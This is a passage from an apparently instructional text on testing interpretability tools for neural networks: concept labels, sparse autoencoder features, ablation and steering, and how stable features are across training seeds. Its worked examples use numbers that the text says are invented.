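| Photographs | Number | Correctly classified | Grassland raises the zebra output in | TCAV score for grassland |
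|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large zebras | 80 | 76 | 50 | 0.63 |
| Small zebras | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0.00 |
| All | 100 | 84 | 50 | 0.50 |

Over the whole class, grassland scores 0.5, and ConceptExplainer would leave it off its list. In the 20 photographs of small zebras, grassland lowers the output every time, and the network gets 12 wrong. Grassland is therefore a good candidate for the cause of these errors, and step 6 would be to replace the grass in those photographs.

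When there is no obvious way to divide the images, they can be grouped by how the network classified them. *Sparks of Explainability* scores how important each concept was to an image's classification, then places images with similar importance scores near one another. Two lemons that look alike may end up far apart if the network relied on different concepts to recognise them. Users can then find several strategies within one class and see how many images each covers.

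The more subgroups someone tries, the more likely one of them will stand out by chance. A pattern found this way needs to be checked on images that weren't used to find it.

A user can also apply the same steps in reverse, starting with a single photograph and moving to larger groups. The llama error suggests that GoogLeNet tends to misclassify small animals on grass. A user could collect other photographs of small zebras, then small horses and cows, and count the errors on grass and on other backgrounds. If the errors are as common on sand or snow, the animal's size is a more likely explanation than the grass.

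## Testing whether a label fits and the concept affects the output

Whether a feature's label is right and whether the feature affects the model's output are separate questions. A feature labelled "plants" in an explorer may respond to every plant in a text without affecting what the model writes, and a feature with the wrong label can have a large effect. Users can check the label by comparing it with inputs that do and don't activate the feature, but to find out whether the model uses the feature, they have to change it and watch the output.

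### Why the strongest examples mislead

Most labels are based on the inputs that activate a neuron or feature most strongly. A label can fit all of these inputs and still be too narrow, because the feature also activates weakly on something else, or too broad, because the feature doesn't activate on much of what the label covers. The strongest examples can't show that a label is too broad, since they all activate the feature.

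A fair test of a label needs examples from every level of activation. It also needs inputs that someone chose because they contain the concept, without looking at the activations, and text that wasn't used to write the label.

Testing a label on new text can miss its errors if that text is too similar to the examples used to write the label. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for features that detect a word's first letter in 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. The feature's tokens roughly matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to detect a "b" near the start of a word. A written rule for this feature scored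 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

### ConceptViz's matrix and the "plant" feature

ConceptViz has a display for finding passages that a feature's description doesn't fit. It samples passages at different activation levels and ranks them twice, by the feature's highest activation in each passage and by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the description. It then plots one rank against the other.

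If the description is good, the points lie near the diagonal. A passage plotted in the upper left strongly activates the feature but has little to do with the description, so the description may be too narrow. A passage plotted in the lower right fits the description but barely activates the feature, so the description may be too broad.

For the "plant" feature, number 983, the passage in which "plant" means a factory was a point in the upper left. The ConceptViz user then entered new text containing the word and saw the same pattern. The user also steered the model's response to the prompt "I walked into the most beautiful garden in the world and wanted". Strengthening the feature produced more botanical words, and suppressing it made the text focus more on the surroundings and the narrator's feelings. Li and colleagues conclude that the feature is connected with both the word and its botanical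 meaning.

The steering result is weak evidence for the botanical meaning, because a garden prompt already makes plants likely. A prompt about a carmaker closing one of its sites would be a better test. If strengthening the feature on that prompt produced "plant" in the sense of a factory, the feature would be promoting the word rather than the botanical meaning.

An outlying point in the matrix is a reason to read the passage, but it doesn't show that the description is wrong. The matrix compares a whole passage with a short description, so a passage about a divorce that mentions a houseplant once may look like an anomaly even though the description is right. And because both axes show ranks, some passage always ranks first in similarity, even if none of the sample is about plants.

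### Scoring explanations automatically

Nobody can read the passages for 16,384 features in every layer, so researchers have language models score the explanations. In simulation, the scorer reads the explanation and predicts the feature's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In fuzzing, the scorer receives passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

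A high score doesn't always show that the explanation is good. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. Each activating example was a 17-token window cut around the strongest activation, so the important token was nearly always the ninth. A rule that didn't use the explanation and answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over activating and non-activating examples. Language models given the explanations were right 83.8% of the time.

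Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. If the marks on the non-activating examples were placed at random, the rule would score 88.0%, no longer clearly better than the language models. Chen also found few signs that the models had used the shortcut, although only 16 examples per model could have revealed it. The models may well have judged the explanations properly, but their scores alone aren't enough evidence of that.

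To address this, Chen cuts passages at random positions and repeats the test with explanations shuffled among the features. On such passages, a commercial model called Jev had a correlation of 0.331 using the real explanations and 0.013 using the shuffled ones. The gap is good evidence that the score depends on the content of the explanations.

Other choices in the test matter as well:

- Yes-or-no scoring loses information about strength. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes 80 artificial features with a strong, a middle and a zero level of activation. For each, the test compared the correct explanation with one that swapped the strong and middle levels. Both predict activity on the same inputs, so a yes-or-no test cannot separate them. Counting ties as half, a scoring rule that kept the levels apart preferred the correct explanation 42 percentage points more often.
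- The sample of passages affects both the explanation and its score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) measures this by drawing 10 passages from a feature's top 100, five separate times, and writing a new explanation after each draw. Its title gives the conclusion, that such choices dominate the variance in scores.
- The non-activating examples can be too easy. In the human evaluation for *SAEExplainer*, annotators read an explanation and chose between a text that activated the feature and one with a similar meaning that did not. An explanation such as "gardening" would be little help if both texts were about gardens.

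Automatic scoring has recently spread to image models. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) divided each image into a grid of 16 patches and had a captioning model describe each patch. A language model read the captions and activations for five images that strongly activated a feature, and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then used the explanation to predict the activations for five other strongly activating images and five random ones.

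The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and dataset, even though all the autoencoders reproduced the networks' activations accurately. Shuffling the captions in one of these combinations lowered the score from 0.35 to about zero, so the score does depend on which caption goes with which image. But a low score can also mean that the captions left out the relevant detail. Half of the test images were random, so part of a high score may come from telling the random images from the others without locating the concept.

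Chiaburu and colleagues compared the language model's scores with scores from people doing the same task for two features, "branches" and "water". Across 14 images the correlation was 0.62, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, which is encouraging but very imprecise. The score did not correlate with another measure meant to show whether a feature has a single meaning, so someone comparing two autoencoders could reach opposite conclusions depending on the measure.

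### When several features share a concept

A label can fail because no single feature represents the whole concept. In one of the autoencoders that Zhang and colleagues studied, the feature for words beginning with "s" did not activate on 682 such tokens, and 306 of these activated a feature for "st" instead. A user who tested only the "s" feature would underestimate how well the autoencoder represents the letter.

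Features that are too broad individually can also be precise together. Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on embeddings of photographs and counted an image as showing a concept only if every feature in a chosen set was active. For tench, the best single feature in one autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.446, while five features together reached 0.768. For one-star Yelp reviews, three features raised the score only from 0.541 to 0.590. For 12 of 15 concepts, though, the highest score in all their tests came from a single feature of a k-sparse autoencoder.

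This matters for tests of the model's output too, because removing one of several features that carry the same information may change very little.

### Relevance, ablation and steering

Relevance scores divide up an output that the model has already produced. In the basic form of the method behind SemanticLens's scores, each neuron j passes its relevance back to the neurons i that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

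Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here a is a neuron's activation and w is the weight of a connection. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and two earlier neurons contribute 3 and 1 to it, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. The calculation doesn't remove any neurons, so it can't show what the model would have done without one. Dreyer and colleagues therefore followed up their relevance scores for "ox" with tests on generated pictures.

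Ablation removes a neuron, feature or group and measures the change in the output. For a feature of a sparse autoencoder, this means subtracting its contribution from the layer's activations x:

x′ = x − fᵢvᵢ

Some programs set the feature's activation fᵢ to zero and pass on the autoencoder's reconstruction of x, but the reconstruction is imperfect and can change the output by itself. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore uses a run with an unedited reconstruction as the baseline. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) add the reconstruction error back so that only the chosen feature changes.

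Steering strengthens a feature instead. ConceptViz adds a fixed multiple of the direction, x′ = x + αvᵢ. Jørgensen and Hansen set the feature's activation to a chosen value α, which amounts to:

x′ = x + (α − fᵢ)vᵢ

With an activation of 4 and α = 10, this adds 6 times the direction. With α = 0, it is the same as ablation. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on the inputs tested, while steering suggests that it is sufficient in a given context.

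Relevance scores, ablation, and strengthening a feature can give different results. Suppose an output is the sum of two features' activations, capped at 1, and both activations are 1. Dividing the output equally gives each feature a relevance of 0.5. Removing either feature changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. If both activations start at 0, raising either one to 1 raises the output to 1. Someone who only removed one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

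Real models have backups of this kind. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how later components adjust when an earlier one is removed, so ablation understates the removed component's importance. For instance, one part of GPT-2 Small suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. Removing a component that promotes the word also weakens the suppression, which partly restores the prediction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backups by removing the main components and then looking for others that have become important. A language model can also store the same information at several tokens, which is one reason *Many Are My Names* (2026) prefers steering to ablation.

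Ablation can mislead in the other direction if it damages the model generally. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) checks for this in a toy model with known features by dividing the drop in the intended feature by the average change in all the others. A drop of 2 with an average change of 0.1 elsewhere gives a ratio of 20. A ratio near 1 means the ablation affects the intended feature about as much as it affects the others on average.

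Park and colleagues suggested removing neurons from NeuroCartography's groups and tracking the network's accuracy, but left this to future work. Such a test could show whether the neurons in a "dog face" group are redundant. If they are, accuracy on dog breeds should not fall much until most of the group is removed.

Steering also produces false negatives, some of them because of the strength used. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that 2.7% of the features tested in layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model didn't respond at any strength tried, compared with 46% in layer 36. The unresponsive features might have responded to stronger steering, but strong steering creates activations that never occur in the model's ordinary use.

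Other features respond to a concept without promoting it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model that is active on the word "primary". Strong steering with this feature made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". By contrast, strengthening a feature in layer 22 made the model write about hair, although the words that activated the feature had nothing to do with hair. A browser that labelled this second feature by its top examples would miss its effect on the output.

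To find features like the one for hair, Arad and colleagues compute an output score. They list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most promotes, strengthen the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and find the highest-ranked of these tokens:

output score = P(after) − P(before), where P = (1 − r/|V|) p

Here p is the token's probability, r is its rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. In the Gemma-2 models, most features in the first half of the layers had scores near zero, and high scores appeared mainly in the last third. Feature 983 is in layer 4 of 26, which is another reason to repeat the "plant" test with other prompts. Later layers may still use a low-scoring feature to compute something other than the next word.

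### How sparse autoencoders compare with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders with other methods on two tasks, detecting a concept in text and making a model write about it (steering). It uses 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models. The detection texts include difficult negatives, which lack the concept but use a related word in another sense. For steering, a language model gives each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

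| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

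The last two rows show that the two claims are separate, because choosing the feature with labelled examples made it much better at detecting the concept but no better for steering. Even the detection score of 0.917 was barely higher than the 0.914 reached by a classifier that only counted words.

Later papers dispute how poor the features are. Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1 and reached steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 in two layers of Gemma-2-9B, where Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but a good part of the gain comes from other differences in the set-up, because their scores without the filter were already 0.293 and 0.387. The filter also drops concepts whose features steer badly, while the scores for the other methods cover all concepts.

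Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features using the tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, instead of a language model's descriptions. For several forums, the resulting features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting. They selected up to 50 pairs of features and labels per forum and tuned the steering strength for each pair, so the result applies to the best features and is little evidence about typical ones. Leaving the output score out of the selection made only a modest difference, so good labels can identify features that affect the output even without a causal test.

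The relation is loose, though. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 autoencoders and found a fairly weak tendency for the more interpretable ones to steer better (a rank correlation of about 0.30). *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour were often not the best for steering it. People who pick a feature in an explorer usually rely on the kind of label that did worst in AxBench, so they need to test separately how the feature affects the output.

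### A test plan for the "plant" feature

Suppose a user wants to test the claim that feature 983 represents vegetation and that Gemma-2-2b uses it. All the results below are invented.

1. Write down what the claim predicts. The feature should be active on "fern" and "seedling" as well as on the botanical "plant", and inactive on the industrial "plant". Removing it should make the model worse at continuing sentences about vegetation.
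2. Collect 200 sentences of each of the four kinds in the table below, from several sources that played no part in the label. Use half of them to make choices and keep the other half for the final measurements.
3. Record the feature's activation on the final half. Also read a sample of ordinary text from each activation level, in case the feature responds to something nobody thought of.

| Sentences in the final half | Number | Feature active in |
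|---|---|---|
| "Plant" meaning vegetation | 100 | 96 |
| "Plant" meaning a factory | 100 | 88 |
| Vegetation without the word "plant" | 100 | 12 |
| Gardens or factories, without vegetation or the word "plant" | 100 | 0 |

The label "vegetation" has a precision of 0.55 (108 of the 196 activating sentences are about vegetation) and a recall of 0.54. The label "the word 'plant'" fits better, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.92. If a language model does the scoring, the user should also have it score labels shuffled from other features, to see how high mismatched labels score.

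4. Look for other features that carry the same information. In the half set aside for making choices, suppose three more features are usually active on "plant". The user fixes this group of four before looking at the final half. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) makes a similar separation for image models, and tests a feature only if it is active on at least eight images for selection and eight for scoring.
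5. Choose the control groups. *REINS* (2026) compares its chosen features with an equal number of random ones. Here the random groups should also match the "plant" group in how often their features are active on the test sentences. Most features are inactive on any given token, and removing an inactive feature does nothing, so almost any active group would beat an unmatched random one. Matching the average size of the activations is a further safeguard.
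6. Remove feature 983, then the whole group, then each of 199 matched random groups. Each test sentence mentions the plant early and ends with a word that depends on it, such as "water" for vegetation or "workers" for a factory. The user measures how far the log-probability of that word falls, and does the same for words in the sentence that don't depend on the plant.

| Removed | Fall for vegetation words | Fall for factory words | Fall for unrelated words |
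|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 983 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| The group of four | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Random groups, average | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Random groups, largest | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Removing feature 983 alone has no more effect than removing an average random group. Removing the group of four has a larger effect on vegetation words than removing any of the 199 random groups, which gives a p-value of (0 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.005. The effect is also specific, since unrelated words lose only 0.02.

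7. Steer with the group at several strengths, using prompts about gardens, factories and neither. As a control, add random directions of the same length. If the group promotes "plant" after the factory prompt as well as after the garden prompt, this supports the reading from the ablation.

Given these results, the user would reject the label "vegetation" but keep the claim that the model uses the group. The revised claim is that the four features together represent the word "plant" in both senses. Because the user based this wording on the final sentences, testing it requires a new set of sentences.

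## Testing whether the same concepts would appear again

The four features in the "plant" example come from a single autoencoder. Training starts from random numbers, and many sets of directions can reconstruct a layer's activations almost equally well. A second autoencoder, trained on the same layer from a different random seed, might divide "plant" among six features or have none that match the original four. Image tools have the same problem, because their concepts depend on the choice of layer, photographs and number of clusters. Before attributing a concept to the network, a user needs to know whether it still appears when the tool changes.

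### Rerunning with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared k-sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. They paired the features of two autoencoders one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, which maximizes the average cosine similarity between partners. They did this once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

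By this rule, two dictionaries of 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared about 30% of their features. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automatic test. The feature matched to it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. A browser built on that run might have had no feature for these citations.

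Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They took one as the reference and counted, for each of its features, how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. If feature i has a counterpart in Xᵢ of them, its reappearance rate is:

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95

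The average rate was about 0.75. Roughly half of the features were stable, with a rate of at least 0.95, and about a tenth were unstable, with a rate of at most 0.05.

The 30% and 75% figures measure the same kind of quantity, since the average reappearance rate equals the average share of features with a counterpart in another run. But they come from different matching rules and settings. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule that also requires the encoder directions to agree. Their one-to-one pairing matters less, because both teams got nearly the same matches without it. The Llama dictionary was also eight times as large, and size strongly affects the match rate. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes a series of autoencoders in which 91.8% of features had a match across seeds with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest also allowed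 twice as many active features. The two figures therefore can't show that Llama's concepts are less reproducible than GPT-2's.

The type of autoencoder matters too. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same GPT-2 layer:

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activation | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
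| k-sparse | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| One dictionary trained for several values of k | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| A learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The k-sparse type reconstructs the activations most accurately but is the least stable, and allowing more active features (a larger k) makes it less stable still. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), 64.2% of the features of a Pythia dictionary reappeared in both reruns with k = 64, but only 3.4% did with k = 256, where most features were hardly ever active. Longer training helps only up to a point, and in the GPT-2 setting about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

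### What the unstable features do

Unstable features tend to respond to spelling. In Gerasimov and colleagues' sample, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features. The unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%.

To compare the effects of the two kinds, the researchers removed N random stable features or 4N random unstable ones from the autoencoder's output, then passed the result to the rest of GPT-2. Removing the stable features harmed both the reconstruction and the prediction of the next token far more. Unstable features are active less often, but removing four times as many more than makes up for this, since four unstable features are active on 0.72% of tokens in total. However, stable features are sometimes much stronger when active, which may explain part of their larger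 effect.

The unstable features are more than noise. As a set, they lie mostly in a smaller region of the activation space, and the region found with one seed also fits the unstable features found with others. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data made from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but features for the 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, because each run found the plane but divided it up differently.

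This is a plausible account of GPT-2 as well, though the researchers don't claim that it explains every unstable feature. The region in GPT-2 is much less specific than a plane. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions really uses, is around 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, so we learn little about which concept a feature represents from knowing that it lies in this region.

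Matched features with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so they are clearly related but may do different things. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests this in the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP by removing a feature, separately removing its partner from another seed, and comparing the changes in the model's output. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size, and none passed when the partners were shuffled among the features.

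Much of this can be predicted from what the two features add at their own layer. The relative error there is:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the similarity of the activations across image patches, and r is the strength of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. If c and ρ are both 0.9 and r is 1, the error is 0.38, above the limit of 0.25. The error is at least 1 − (cρ)² for any r, so cρ must be at least 0.87 to meet the limit. Two features with a direction similarity of 0.7 would fail at this layer even if they were active on exactly the same patches.

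### Changing the size of the dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match in a smaller one with 768 features. One of these 657 responded to "make sure", and the nearest feature in the smaller autoencoder had a similarity of only about 0.3. When the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose by 0.589, compared with 0.293 for the larger one, which suggests that the smaller one lacked the information altogether.

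Larger dictionaries add missing concepts, but they also combine existing ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can instead have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and needs only one active at a time. Training therefore favours the nine features, even if the network keeps colour and shape separate.

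Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is incomplete.

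SAE Semantic Explorer has about four times as many features for each layer of Gemma-2-2b as ConceptViz. A concept that appears as one point in ConceptViz may therefore be several in SAE Semantic Explorer, or may be missing from one of them. A user can still compare two concepts within one dictionary, but the number of features for plants depends on the dictionary, so it doesn't show how many plant concepts Gemma has.

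### Running the tool on an untrained network

If a tool finds equally convincing concepts in a network that has learned nothing, its concepts are weak evidence of learning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and random versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, trained autoencoders on the randomized models, and had a language model describe and score 100 features from each autoencoder. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model, but the gap was wider for the smallest models.

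This is probably because a random network's output still depends on which word it received. An autoencoder can then learn a feature for a single word, and such a feature is easy to describe. To check this, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh random numbers each time a word occurred, so that the input no longer identified the word. The scores fell to near chance.

The two kinds of network do differ in how varied their features' words are. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, −Σ π(v) log π(v), where π(v) is the share of a feature's activation that falls on word v. The entropy is 0 for a feature active on one word and about 2.1 for a feature spread equally over eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. By this measure, an early-layer feature for the word "plant" is weak evidence of what Gemma learned, even if its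 label is exactly right. A feature active on "fern", "seedling" and "oak" would be stronger evidence.

Reappearance rates also distinguish trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis on a random GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many of the descriptions still scored well. Good descriptions and high reappearance rates are therefore separate evidence, and a tool that shows only descriptions leaves out the evidence that would have revealed that the network was random.

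### Changing the images, clusters or layer

For image tools, the best evidence comes from changing the probe dataset, the collection of images used to find out what a network responds to. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier using two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on the dataset. For example, it labelled neuron 239 a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

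Many of the labels were probably just the best available match in a particular set of photographs. A neuron with different labels on the two datasets could be polysemantic, with each dataset revealing one of its meanings, but the researchers found that the label from one dataset usually fell below the method's threshold on the other.

Concept activation vectors changed even more. For 32 concepts that were common enough in both datasets, the vectors from ADE20k and Pascal had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, although both detected their concepts well. This can happen because many directions can separate images with a concept from images without it, and the images without it also differ between the datasets. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. These differences in direction can also change TCAV scores.

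A third method explained the classifier's predictions as a weighted sum of concepts. With ADE20k, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. Someone who saw only the Pascal list might have concluded that the classifier was badly flawed.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using probe images similar to the network's training data. NeuroCartography and ACE do this, using ImageNet photographs to probe ImageNet classifiers. This is a sensible default, but anyone studying how a classifier behaves in a particular hospital also needs images from that hospital.

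The number of clusters in ACE plays the same role as dictionary size in an autoencoder. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats both methods as versions of one problem, with ACE limited to describing each segment by a single cluster centre. Even with the number of clusters fixed, k-means can give different clusters from different starting points.

Coarse groups may be more reliable than fine ones. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) grouped the features from repeated runs on the image model CLIP and compared the centres of the groups. A score of 1 meant that the runs agreed as well as repeated clusterings of a single dictionary. For their own type of dictionary, the score was 1 with 192 features per group and 0.88 with three. If ACE's segments behave similarly, "wheels" should reappear more reliably than "shiny wheels with five spokes", but this would have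 to be tested on the segments themselves.

Nicolson and colleagues showed that changing the layer can reverse a concept's apparent influence. The choice of layer also affects how reproducible the features are. In GPT-2 and Gemma-2, the share of unstable features is generally smaller in later layers, though some Pythia models don't follow this pattern.

### Making the results more stable

Fel and colleagues tie the features to real data. They first summarise the activations with 32,000 cluster centres, then build each feature's direction from them:

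dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ + λᵢ

The weights wᵢⱼ are never negative and add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the centres cⱼ. The term λᵢ is a small correction. On DINOv2, the average similarity between matched features was 0.93, up from 0.54 for a k-sparse autoencoder, with almost no loss of accuracy.

This result is weaker than it looks. In the published pseudocode, every dictionary starts out as a list of the cluster centres, so two runs with the same centres begin with identical directions. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the method's stability to this kind of initialization and to how the researchers measured it. Runs that begin with the same directions can end with similar ones for reasons unrelated to the network, and reusing one seed would make them agree perfectly. Gerasimov and colleagues also couldn't get competitive accuracy from the method on text.

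The same caution applies to Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose report that, according to its developers, all the autoencoders started from the same seed. Some of the similarity between features in neighbouring layers may therefore come from the shared seed.

Pooling avoids this weakness by using runs that started differently. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the features from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates and trained the new dictionary briefly. It was about as accurate as an ordinary one. Its descriptions scored slightly higher (0.850 compared with 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two other benchmarks. A pooled dictionary suits an explorer well, though it requires several training runs and leaves out rare features that only some runs find.

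Choi and colleagues change the training by replacing the ordinary encoder, which estimates all the activations in one quick step, with a search for the best activations for each input. Across 36 settings, the average similarity of matched directions reached 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of six other types but only 1.9% above the best of them. Agreement between activations improved more, by 13.3% over the best alternative. The search makes training slower, and the tests covered only fairly small models.

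People who browse someone else's autoencoder usually can't retrain it, but Lim and colleagues offer a way to estimate a feature's stability from six statistics of a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the estimate ranks the stable one higher 87% of the time. The most useful statistic is how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours, and crowded features were more stable than isolated ones. An isolated feature in SAE Semantic Explorer, which compares directions, is therefore more likely than a crowded one to be a product of the random seed, even if it looks like an interesting rare concept.

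### A procedure for a concept explorer

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report the consistency of features as a matter of routine. An explorer could do this for each concept as follows:

1. Keep one run as the reference and repeat it at least ten times with new seeds. Shuffle the training data as well. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the order of the data fixed, which probably makes features easier to match.
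2. Match the concepts. For autoencoder features, compare both the directions and the activations on the same new inputs. For groups of neurons, compare their members. For clusters of image segments, sort the same new segments into both sets of clusters and measure the overlap. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports matches at thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which shows how much depends on the cut-off.
3. Estimate how many matches would occur by chance. Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random and found that no pair reached 0.7.
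4. Show the reappearance rate beside each concept, with the number of reruns. A feature with a true rate of 0.5 will reappear in both of two reruns a quarter of the time. Even nine matches out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.55 to nearly 1.
5. Change the dictionary size or number of clusters, the layer and the probe data, one at a time. Directions in different layers aren't directly comparable, so compare activations there.
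6. Run everything, including the naming and scoring, on a network of the same design with random weights.
7. Repeat any test that supports a conclusion. If removing the "plant" features makes Gemma worse at sentences about plants, find the corresponding group in each rerun and remove that too. The effect may be stable even if the individual features are not.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

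| Concept | Found in 10 reruns | Dictionary twice as large | Different text | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "plant" | 10 | Same feature | Found | Found |
| Vegetation, in any words | 9 | Split into trees, crops and flowers | Found | Not found |
| Superheroes | 8 | Same feature | Found only in film reviews | Not found |
| Words beginning with "sta" | 1 | Not found | Not found | Found |

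The feature for the word "plant" is the most reproducible, but it may show only that the network represents its input. "Vegetation" is a better candidate for something Gemma learned, although the number of features it occupies depends on the dictionary. The user should report "superheroes" together with the text that revealed it. The "sta" feature is probably specific to one training run, but Gemma could still represent the spelling of these words, with each run dividing that representation differently.

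## Testing whether people read the tools correctly

People may draw the wrong conclusions from a concept even when its label is accurate and it reappears in every rerun. Most studies of explorers have asked people whether the concepts look coherent or whether they like the tool. Few have measured whether people can predict the model's behavior better after using it.

### Agreeing on what a concept shows

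Park and colleagues tested NeuroCartography's groups of neurons on 244 crowd workers, who made 3,374 judgements. Each question showed example patches for six neurons. Usually five came from one group, and the sixth, the intruder, was chosen at random from the rest of the network. NeuroCartography had formed some of these groups, and the researchers had picked others by hand. In 14% of the sets, all six neurons were random. Workers selected the neurons that belonged together, if they saw any, and described what they had in common.

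| | Hand-picked groups | NeuroCartography's groups | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
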